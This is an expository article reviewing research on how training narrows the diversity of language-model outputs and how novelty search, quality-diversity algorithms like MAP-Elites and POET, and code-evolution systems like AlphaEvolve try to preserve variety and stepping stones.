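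Variety among correct answers can help with voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and keeping the most frequent one. On GSM8K, voting among sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4, though Think had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two versions that were each right about 49 percent of the time on an algebra test. The one with twice the variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. On questions built around popular misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for every model, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

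### Better stories, and fewer of them

In creative writing, quality rose as variety fell in the Think and Instruct lines. The RL-Zero line, whose training did not reward good stories, kept nearly all the base model's variety, but the judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time.

Training made the Think line's stories more alike in meaning but more varied in wording, so a reader who compared only vocabulary would miss the narrowing. On a scale from 0 to 1, variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

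GPT-4.1 mini judged these comparisons. If AI judges prefer predictable text, the win rate of more than 97 percent for Think and Instruct overstates how much better readers would find the stories. This seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, since a base model hasn't been trained to follow requests and often strays from them. But the judge compared stories two at a time, so its choices couldn't reflect the fact that the sixteen stories resemble one another. A reward based on such comparisons doesn't measure that resemblance either.

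The Think line lost even more variety on questions about values and beliefs, with drops of 78 percent on contested topics and 79 percent on common misconceptions. On the contested topics, its answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected a real range of positions or inconsistency.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Jiang and colleagues argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models also give similar replies. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, adapted from real chatbot queries, and sampled 50 replies to each request from each model. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about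 success and wealth, though both came from the same developer.

The best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues mapped replies from 25 models in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such a map captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in their own set of replies, and every clustering method they tried found more than two groups. When they labeled 2,150 replies that Jiang's team had shared, the river appeared in 90 percent and weaving in 3 percent. Again, one idea dominated and many others appeared rarely. Time also drew some of the least varied replies of the twelve metaphor topics they tried, so it is a poor example of how models usually behave.

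This corrects the description but doesn't show that the models were diverse. The rare metaphors still matter when choosing a remedy. If models never produced a third metaphor, only new training could supply one, but if one already appears occasionally, a different prompt might make it more common.

When Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline, made up of replies expressing different ideas for the same prompt, the reported convergence shrank but did not disappear. This baseline may also hide some convergence, because language models wrote the replies. If all models share a way of writing about a topic, that shared style raises the baseline too.

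Human answers would make a better baseline, but they are hard to get. When Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting some through a crowdsourcing service, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Models that vary too much

Where researchers have good human data, models sometimes vary less than people and sometimes more. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than they do.

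Four small models answered three large opinion surveys as if they were members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level. For computer programs, the measure was structural similarity instead of exact matches, and the typical ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Two Gemma models were too uniform, and two Qwen models were too varied.

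Some of the extra variety in the Qwen models' programs may come from programs that don't work, because the models' programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs had all passed their tests. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every language model is too uniform by nature.

Fine-tuning on human answers moved the models toward the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it. On the surveys, every model's typical ratio came within 10 percent of the human level after about 3,000 examples, although small amounts of data first made the best-calibrated model much too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model close enough to the target distribution can't differ much from it in variety. The method requires a sample of answers people already give, so it can restore the existing range of opinion but doesn't train the model to go beyond it.

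### What prompting can restore

Studies disagree about whether a user can recover variety without retraining the model, largely because they tested different methods. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used cannot solve the problem on its own. They tested only one such change, which was to stop the Think models from reasoning before they answered. This lowered accuracy on hard tasks and left variety nearly unchanged, but it is weak evidence about other methods.

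Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a way of choosing words that its inventors designed to allow more variety. With min-p, 61 percent of reply pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. The version of the paper that Schaeffer and colleagues quote calls for solutions in training on the basis of this result, while another version describes training as one part of a broader approach. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the inventors' own human ratings show no gain in variety from min-p, so its failure here is weak evidence about remedies in general.

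They instead tested five rewordings of the prompt across twelve topics and fifteen models. In the strongest, they asked the model to be a poet known for startling images, which nearly tripled one measure of how widely the replies spread in meaning, from 43.7 to 120.2. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the replies that a labeling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of replies that the labeling model could not classify roughly doubled. The rewordings may have produced stranger sentences more reliably than new ideas.

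In Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, the prompt asks for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so it repeats the same joke when asked for one but gives different jokes when asked for a list, because a typical list contains different jokes.

When the researchers repeatedly asked one model for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," it kept writing about a vanished woman named Elara. With verbalized sampling, its stories included a friend's farewell by email and the last star going out. Across models, the method raised variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. After DPO, the Tulu 3 model kept 24 percent of the base model's variety in poems with an ordinary prompt and 67 percent with verbalized sampling.

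Asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. On the automatic measure, asking for five poems, stories or jokes without probabilities produced between 59 and 89 percent of the gain. People who compared the outputs reached a similar result for jokes, but for stories they saw almost no benefit from a plain list and a clear benefit from verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage was 92.8 percent with the plain request and 77.6 percent with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

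Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a distribution of answers but did not follow it when answering one call at a time. When they told it to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. Six changes to the prompt and a step-by-step sampling procedure failed to fix the separate answers. Raising the randomness setting was not a solution either, because some target distributions would have required a setting near 17, and the maximum is 2.

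The same difference appeared on 100 real survey questions. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the human results. The error was 46 percent when GPT-4o answered as 100 different people, one at a time, and 22 percent when it estimated the distribution of answers in a single response. Varying the wording of the question and the order of the options lowered the one-at-a-time error to 36 percent.

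The papers' results agree more than their conclusions do. Asking for many answers at once recovers a good deal of variety, using a cleverer prompt for one answer recovers less, and changing how the model picks its words did little in these tests. An editor who wants sixteen stories can ask for them in lists. But sixteen people who each want one story have no reason to ask for a list, so variety across their stories depends on what the provider builds into the product. Jang and colleagues add that their remedies can only redistribute probability among answers to which the model already gives some probability. Prompting can bring back a rare metaphor, but these studies give no evidence that it produces one the model could not already have written.

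### Losing the ability to take another view

Prompting also works only if the model can still follow the prompt. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training on one set of values weakens that ability. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six such differences, they trained a separate copy of each model toward each side. They then asked new questions, sometimes with no guidance and sometimes with an instruction to answer from a stated side.

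Without guidance, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question, as intended. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the opposing side when told to. This happened with fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback. For the last two, the decline was greater when the penalty for leaving the reference policy was weaker. The decline also appeared on topics left out of the training. The models kept the ability to answer from the opposing side longer when they answered in their own words. Some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it, until further training weakened that as well.

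The models were mostly unable to follow the instructions, rather than refusing to. When Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked which of two answers expressed it, the models also failed on most of the questions where they had failed to follow instructions. The experiment exaggerates ordinary training, which mixes many aims, and the researchers say they did not intend it to represent deployed systems. But it does show that training that narrows a model's default answers can also narrow its abilities.

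A short round of extra training repaired much of the damage. Training a Llama model to match its answers to both sides raised its success at following either side from near zero to over 90 percent on new questions, and the model largely kept its trained default. Some of that gain may have come from the close resemblance between the training and test questions. The repair also required examples from the side that the model had lost, so the developers had to know which view was missing.

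## When pursuing a goal hides the steps toward it

Besides losing variety among known answers, a program can fail to reach an answer that nobody has found yet, even when it has a correct test for recognizing that answer. Such a program usually scores each attempt by how close it comes to the goal and builds on the best-scoring attempts. This works only if getting closer now makes it easier to reach the goal later. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the finger trap as a counterexample. Pulling the fingers apart seems like the direct way to free them but makes no progress. Pushing them together opens the trap, even though it looks like a step backward.

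An objective is deceptive when local improvements in its score lead a search away from the best solution. Some of the stepping stones, the intermediate results that make that solution reachable, score poorly on the objective.

Lehman and Stanley's main example is a simulated robot that has a fixed time to get from the start of a maze to the finish. A small neural network steers it using sensors that detect nearby walls and the direction of the finish. The goal-based score is higher the closer the robot ends up to the finish, measured in a straight line through any walls. The real route first leads away from the finish, and some dead ends come close to it, so a robot stuck in one of those dead ends outscores a robot that has started along the real route. An evolutionary algorithm that breeds from the top scorers soon fills the dead ends with robots, and small changes to those robots rarely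 get them out.

### Rewarding new behavior

Novelty search, Lehman and Stanley's alternative, ignores the distance to the finish and rewards a robot for ending up where few others have. It repeats four steps:

1. Run each robot and record a description of its behavior. In the mazes, this is the robot's final position.
2. Measure how far that description lies from its nearest neighbors, counting both the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were unusual when they appeared.
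3. Add the robot to the archive if its average distance is above a threshold.
4. Breed the next robots from those with the largest average distances, making random changes to their networks.

The novelty of robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), with i running from 1 to k,

where μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbor. In the mazes, k was 15 and dist was the square of the straight-line distance between two final positions.

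Suppose k is 3. A robot in a crowded dead end, with neighbors 1, 2 and 2 units away, has a novelty of (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot in an empty corridor, with neighbors 10, 11 and 13 units away, has a novelty of 130. The second robot reproduces even if it is farther from the finish. As its descendants crowd the corridor, novelty there falls and the search moves elsewhere. The program checks whether each robot has reached the finish only to know when to stop.

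This is more efficient than trying every possible network, because many different networks steer a robot to the same place. The evolutionary algorithm also starts with small networks and adds connections gradually, so simple behaviors tend to come before complicated ones.

### Two mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with goal-based search and with a control that scored robots at random. All three used the same evolutionary algorithm and ran 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations (robot attempts) per run.

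| Method | Medium maze: runs solved | Average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Goal-based search | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | – |
| Random selection | 21 | – | 4 | – |

In the medium maze, scoring networks by their distance to the finish helped, since goal-based search always succeeded and random selection failed about half the time. In the hard maze, it helped no more than scoring them at random. The algorithm's standard mechanism for protecting diversity, which makes similar networks compete mainly with each other, did not prevent this failure.

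The second test used a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Novelty search described each robot by its position at every second. Over 50 runs per method, the best walkers averaged 4.04 meters under novelty search and 2.88 meters under goal-based search. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 meters. More than 40 percent of the goal-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, presumably because lunging forward and falling covers more ground at first than clumsy stepping.

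The walking result is weaker evidence than the hard maze result because it is a difference in average distance, distances varied much more under novelty search, and the experiment had no random-selection control. But it shows the effect in a task that was not designed around dead ends.

### Where novelty search gets lost

Novelty search relied heavily on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could keep earning novelty by wandering in slightly different directions outside the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and goal-based search in 2, a difference that could be chance. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, also acknowledge that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted spaces. Most problems where people hope for discoveries have no such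 boundaries, so this is a serious limit on novelty search, though it gives no reason to prefer the goal-based score.

Someone must also choose how to describe behavior. A robot's final position suits a maze because the task is to reach a particular place. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, point out that the robot's final direction would be a bad choice, because it could produce every possible value by turning on the spot.

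The description can be crude, however. Recording 200 positions along the robot's route instead of one caused no significant loss in the hard maze. Dividing the maze into a four-by-four grid, and treating all robots in the same square as identical, made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. The worst choice Lehman and Stanley tried was to describe a robot only by its distance from the finish. This treats a robot in a dead end the same as one on the real route if both are equally far away. With this description, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, which still beat goal-based search.

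So the designer doesn't need to know the route, but still needs some idea of which differences matter. Part of the problem of specifying values therefore remains. For example, a search for new medicines that describes each one only by its chemical structure rewards new structures whether or not their side effects differ.

### Pictures that nobody planned

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and got a new set of variations. Users could publish their results for others to continue from. Each image came from a small network that calculated the shade of every pixel from its position. Over 74 generations, a series of users bred a convincing skull by way of images that looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish.

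Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six Picbreeder images and tried to evolve them again as targets. They used the same algorithm and type of network, but a program, rather than people, picked the parents by how closely they resembled the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 images. It succeeded in 14 runs for the simplest pattern, 11 for a crescent and one for an eye. It failed every time for an abstract warped pattern, a butterfly and the skull. The eye took 4,840 generations, compared with 12 on Picbreeder.

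Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would not help, because the skull's ancestors don't look like a skull and such a measure would penalize them more. Even the successes had larger networks, with about 20 functions in the evolved crescents compared with 7 in the original.

The comparison is uneven because nobody on Picbreeder had to find that particular skull. Users found thousands of interesting images, but finding one of the many images people might like is far easier than finding one chosen in advance. Woolley and Stanley say that breeding the skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person, and that users who arrive with a target often find the site frustrating. They also did not try novelty search on the six targets. The study shows that resemblance to the target is a poor guide to finding these images, but it does not show that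 a search without a target would find any given one of them more often.

The failure also depended on the search method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reproduced the skull almost exactly with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce its error. This worked only after they had rearranged the original network into regular layers. They used that layout for a new network, which they trained from random weights.

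The copy was disorganized inside. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could change the width of the mouth or make the skull wink while leaving it a skull, but changing one in the copy produced meaningless distortions. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for the butterfly. Kumar and colleagues suspect that training toward fixed objectives also leaves large AI models disorganized, which would make it harder for them to build on what they have learned. This is a hypothesis based on a few small pictures. Gradient descent also had the finished skull to copy, which someone trying to discover the first one would not have.

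Removing the target doesn't guarantee discovery either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images replaced the users and were given no target. On a measure of visual variety among the published images, the standard AI version scored 0.614, about the same as choosing at random (0.612) and below the human collection (0.681). The AI models kept returning to the same images and published dozens of near copies. Giving them up to 1,000 different personalities raised variety to about the human level, but 10 to 20 percent of the images in these collections were noisy patterns that depicted nothing recognizable. Picbreeder's success seems to have depended on who was choosing as well as on the absence of a shared goal.

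### Can greatness be planned?

In their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extend the argument from algorithms to human achievement. They argue that people seldom reach very ambitious goals by measuring progress toward them, because the stepping stones don't resemble the goal. They think people do better by following what is new and interesting. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the technical version of this argument, which is that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is for deciding which direction to take.

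Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude from the experiments that novelty search is simply better than goal-based search. They suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective to refine it.

Their maze also shows that a goal can be a good test of success but a poor guide to search. Finishing within five units of the end point is a good test of whether a robot has solved the maze, but straight-line distance to that point misleads the search. In their 2013 study, Woolley and Stanley kept the test but rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the real route. In the hard maze, goal-based search with waypoints needed 26,954 evaluations on average, compared with 33,320 for novelty search. With the ordinary distance score, only 4 of 30 runs succeeded. Pursuing a goal was therefore not the obstacle in itself. However, placing the waypoints requires knowing the route in advance,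 which is not possible in a real discovery.

The fastest searches in that study were by people trying to solve the maze. Six volunteers with experience of evolutionary algorithms picked out promising robots and chose when to run novelty search, ordinary breeding or goal-based optimization. They averaged 7,481 evaluations and about 32 choices per solution. They had the advantage of seeing the maze from above, but they had a goal throughout and used novelty search to help reach it.

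Boldi, Ding and Spector challenge the thesis more directly in *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023). They solved deceptive problems by splitting the objective into parts, without measuring novelty or deliberately preserving diversity. In their version of the maze, a robot earns points for moving toward the finish and loses them for moving away. Boldi and colleagues kept a separate total for each region of the maze instead of adding up all the points.

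They then chose parents by lexicase selection. For each parent, the algorithm puts the regions in a new random order, keeps only the robots with the best total in the first region, then keeps the best of those in the second, and so on until one robot is left or the regions run out. If several robots remain, it picks one at random.

Suppose robot A gains 8 points in the first region but never reaches the second. Robot B takes a detour that loses 2 points in the first region, then gains 5 in the second. Ordinary selection compares their totals, 8 and 3, and picks robot A, which is stuck. Lexicase selection picks robot B whenever the second region comes first in the order, because the points lost on the detour are not subtracted from the points it made possible.

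In the deceptive maze, every version that split the objective found a robot that reached the finish, but the version that used a single total score did not. The split versions also found one faster than MAP-Elites, an algorithm that collects the best solution of each of many kinds. On a chess puzzle in which a knight must visit every square exactly once, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites when Boldi and colleagues split the board into 16 or 64 parts.

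These results come from ten runs per method on small problems, and Boldi and colleagues did not compare their method with novelty search. Lexicase selection also preserves diversity as a side effect, since a robot that is best in only one region can still become a parent. Dividing the maze by location uses much the same knowledge as describing robots by their final position, though that knowledge may not be essential, because splitting the points by time instead of location worked about as well in the deceptive maze. The experiments are good evidence that deception can come from adding everything into one score, and that a search can avoid it without giving up its objective.

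Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that adaptation in living things needs both optimization and novelty search. In their view, optimization suits problems that people can already define, while novelty search can find solutions, and even goals, that were not part of the original problem. This account fits the maze results better than a general case against objectives does. It also allows for discoveries made under a fixed test, such as recent AI proofs of open mathematical problems. A proof checker that only accepts or rejects can't steer a search toward a near miss, but it also gives no guidance until a proof passes.

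Novelty search can make up for a goal that guides the search poorly, but it can't correct a poor test of success. If a specification of human values leaves out something important, a wider search may produce an example of it, but a program that measures success by the specification will not detect its value. Lehman and Stanley note that novelty search could go on forever finding robots that stop in slightly different parts of the maze, which would be new but of no interest to anyone. By contrast, a Picbreeder user who was breeding an egg and saw something like a teapot could decide to pursue the teapot instead.

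## Algorithms that collect many different good solutions

Novelty search ignores quality, so much of what it collects may be useless. A quality-diversity algorithm looks for both quality and variety. It keeps the best solution it finds in each of many categories, so a solution competes only with others of its kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, repeat Lehman and Stanley's explanation of why this helps, which is that making butterflies and bacteria race against bears and badgers won't produce the fastest butterfly.

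### A grid of winners

Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, is the model for most later ones. The designer chooses a measure of quality, such as a robot's speed, and a few dimensions along which solutions can differ, such as height and weight. Dividing each dimension into ranges gives a grid of cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Generate some random solutions, measure them, and store the best one in each cell.
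2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant.
3. Measure the copy's quality and find its cell, which may differ from its parent's.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the occupant, which the algorithm then discards. Return to step 2.

Suppose robots can be short, medium or tall, and light, medium or heavy, which makes nine cells. At the start, only two cells contain robots. One robot is short and light, with a speed of 6, and the other is short and medium-weight, with a speed of 4.

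| Parent (speed) | Altered copy (speed) | Result | Cells filled | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | Start | 2 | 10 |
| Short, light (6) | Short, light (5) | Discarded | 2 | 10 |
| Short, medium weight (4) | Medium height and weight (2) | Fills an empty cell | 3 | 12 |
| Medium height and weight (2) | Tall, medium weight (9) | Fills an empty cell | 4 | 21 |
| Tall, medium weight (9) | Medium height and weight (5) | Replaces the robot with speed 2 | 4 | 24 |

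Coverage, the share of cells filled, rises from 22 to 44 percent. Mouret and Clune count only cells that some solution could fill, so if no robot could be both tall and light, the final coverage would be four out of eight, or 50 percent. Total quality is the sum of the scores of the solutions in the cells.

The robot with a speed of 2 was the slowest, so a search that kept only the two fastest would have discarded it. MAP-Elites kept it because its cell was empty, and it became the parent of the fastest robot.

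Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". The networks varied in connection cost and in how modular they were. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites covered more combinations of these two traits than ordinary evolution, random sampling and a version of novelty search with local competition. Its best networks also performed better, even though ordinary evolution selected only for performance.

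Most of the stored networks had parents in nearby cells, but when Mouret and Clune traced the full ancestry of four of them, the lineages passed through distant parts of the grid. Four is a small sample, and they describe their paper as a preliminary draft whose data may change. They also cite a more direct test, in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each aimed at one cell. This result supports the idea that solutions of one kind serve as stepping stones to another.

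### A repertoire for a damaged robot

A stored collection can also be useful when circumstances change. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries that nobody had specified. The algorithm scored each gait by walking speed and placed it in a six-dimensional grid according to the share of time that each leg touched the ground. With five possible values per leg, the grid had 5⁶, or 15,625, cells, and the algorithm filled about 13,000 of them after simulating millions of gaits.

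When damage slowed the real robot, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed. If that gait was slower than predicted, the program lowered its predictions for similar gaits, and the robot tried the next most promising one. It stopped when a tested gait reached more than 90 percent of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

Cully and colleagues damaged the robot by shortening a leg, cutting the leg's power, removing it, or removing two legs. The damaged robot walked at only 0.03 to 0.05 meters per second with a standard hand-designed gait. After about a minute and eight trials, it typically found a gait that reached 0.17 to 0.24 meters per second. The same kind of trial and error failed to find a working gait when it had to search the 36 underlying settings without the stored map.

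The goal of walking fast never changed, so the variety helped without any change in values. The dimensions didn't need to be especially well chosen, since six picked at random from 63 candidates gave similar results. But the designers knew that the robot would have to walk, and they had a simulator good enough to fill the grid in advance.

Later work kept the stored map and tried to make it more efficient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes another recovery method that computes a map with MAP-Elites beforehand. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) proposed that the best solutions in different cells have much in common, so a search that concentrates where they cluster could need fewer evaluations.

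### Inventing the problems as well

In MAP-Elites the task stays the same throughout. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let a program invent tasks while solving them. It began with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground and repeated three operations:

1. Alter the courses whose walkers are doing well, by adding or enlarging gaps, stumps, stairs or rough ground. Keep new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, with priority for the most novel.
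2. Train each walker on its own course.
3. Try each walker on the other courses, and replace a course's walker if a visitor does better.

One walker learned to move across flat ground without fully standing up. The program copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. The program then moved the upright walker back to flat ground, where the gait it had learned on the harder course improved further and scored 349. With the same amount of training, the kneeling gait scored only 309, and the original walker still didn't stand after 3,000 more rounds on flat ground.

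Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on some of POET's hardest courses. The walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling. Across five attempts at each of three courses, the best score was 39.6, well short of the 230 required for success. Training walkers on a series of gradually harder courses leading straight to the target also failed for most of the harder targets.

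These comparisons favor POET because Wang and colleagues chose courses that it had already solved. They acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a course somebody picks in advance, much as Picbreeder's users could not have bred the skull by aiming for it. A fairer test compared POET with a version that had no transfers between courses, since both versions invented their own courses. Three runs without transfers solved none of the courses in the hardest category, while the full system solved some in every run.

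POET could still generate only courses that its designers' encoding allowed, with a handful of obstacle types and a maximum size for each. *Enhanced POET* (2020) kept the same loop and made two changes meant to make what it generated more general.

### Archives of computer programs

Random changes usually break a computer program, so in recent systems a language model suggests the changes instead. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025) keeps a database of programs and their scores. At each step it selects a parent program and several others as inspiration, puts them in a prompt, and asks a language model to edit the parent. It then runs the edited program, scores it with a user-supplied function, and stores the result. The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", groups of programs that evolve mostly separately.

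AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Strassen's 1969 algorithm. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75 percent and improved on it in about 20 percent. Google also adopted a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve that recovers, on average, 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources.

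*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of programs that rewrite themselves. The system started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, an agent from the archive modified its own code, and the system tested the new version on programming tasks. The archive kept every version that could still edit code, however low its score. The researchers isolated the agents from other systems because self-modification carries safety risks.

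The system chooses parents with a probability proportional to

w = 1/(1 + exp[−10(α − 0.5)]) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the agent's score as a share of tasks solved and n is its number of working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5/5, or 0.10. An agent that solves only 30 percent but has no offspring gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker one.

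After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. These scores are dated, since the agents ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

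Successors have changed how parents are chosen and what the system may rewrite. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of whole family lines, so an agent can get credit for what its descendants achieve. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the system can also rewrite its procedure for improving itself, which was fixed in the original.

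### Taking the archive away

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task subset.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Archive kept, but always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive kept, but the original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

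The drop to 23 percent overstates the value of variety. Without an archive, the system had to build on its latest working version even if that was worse than the one before, so a single bad change could hold back everything that followed. A better comparison is the version that always builds on the best agent, because it removes weaker agents as starting points without discarding progress. Compared with that version, variety added about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. These differences are uncertain because repeated runs can vary. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the paper gives no such figure for the reduced versions. The full system cost about $22,000 for a SWE-bench run, compared with about $10,000 for the version without an archive.

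Novikov and colleagues removed AlphaEvolve's database by giving the language model the same starting program every time. Results got worse on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. But this version couldn't build on its own successes, so the experiment shows the value of accumulating improvements without isolating the value of keeping different solutions.

Two other systems provide narrower comparisons. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares its full system with a simpler version that evolves programs without the paper's added components. To pack 26 circles into a square as well as the full version did, the simpler version needed more than twice as many evaluations. With 32 circles, only the full version beat AlphaEvolve's result. The paper names MAP-Elites as one of the key components, but the full version added others too. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), choosing parent programs by weighted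 random selection worked better than always choosing the best program.

Other experiments are less favorable. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared popular code evolution systems with two simple alternatives on mathematical bounds, agent design, optimization methods and machine learning competitions. The simple methods did as well or better in every area. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that results depend more on the setup around the search than on the search method.

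This doesn't contradict the experiments that removed a component. Designers tune a complex system with all its parts in place, so removing one can hurt performance even if a system designed to be simpler from the start would have done just as well. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) breaks OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, into its components and reaches the conclusion in its title.

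More variety can even go with worse results. *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (2026) compares search methods for choosing how many bits to use for each part of a small language model. The method that selected most strongly for good scores ended with about half the variety of a gentler method and found better solutions. Random sampling kept nearly all its variety and made no progress. The paper reports this only as an association, but it is expected on a problem where improving the score leads fairly directly to better solutions. In *LEVI* (2026), the most widely spread archive was full of low-scoring programs.

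*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 121 runs of four such systems. Most attempts were on branches that contributed nothing to the best program. That is normal in exploration, but about 30 percent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, which looks more like repetition. The best program was typically only four to six edits from the starting one, far fewer than the 74 generations behind Picbreeder's skull. However, the runs lasted just 100 steps, so they are weak evidence about discoveries that need many stepping stones.

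The experiments make a good case for keeping weaker solutions when the score is deceptive, as it was for the walkers. The case is weaker when a capable language model edits programs. The model can already apply many useful techniques, so it may be able to skip intermediate steps that random changes would need.

### Who decides what counts as different?

Dimensions let a designer ask for variety in a feature without deciding how much of it is best. In earlier experiments with simulated soft robots, evolution rarely used a stiff material similar to bone. Mouret and Clune point out that rewarding its use might have produced robots with too much of it. If the amount of bone is a dimension instead, MAP-Elites looks for the best robot at every amount. But the designer still has to think of bone, and the algorithm ignores any feature that is in neither the dimensions nor the quality measure. For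 example, if two medicines fall in the same cell, it keeps the more effective one, even if the other is far less painful to take.

Adding a dimension for everything that might matter soon becomes impractical. If each dimension has five values, six dimensions give 15,625 cells and ten give almost 9.8 million. Mouret describes an alternative that lets the designer choose how many irregular regions, called Voronoi cells, to divide the space into. But as dimensions increase, each region has to cover a wider range of solutions, and the algorithm keeps only one solution from each.

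The dimensions may also miss the differences that matter. In the version of OpenEvolve that *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) uses, the dimensions are a program's length and its distance from other programs in a numerical representation of code. Programs that use the same idea can land in different cells because one is longer, and programs with different ideas can land in the same cell.

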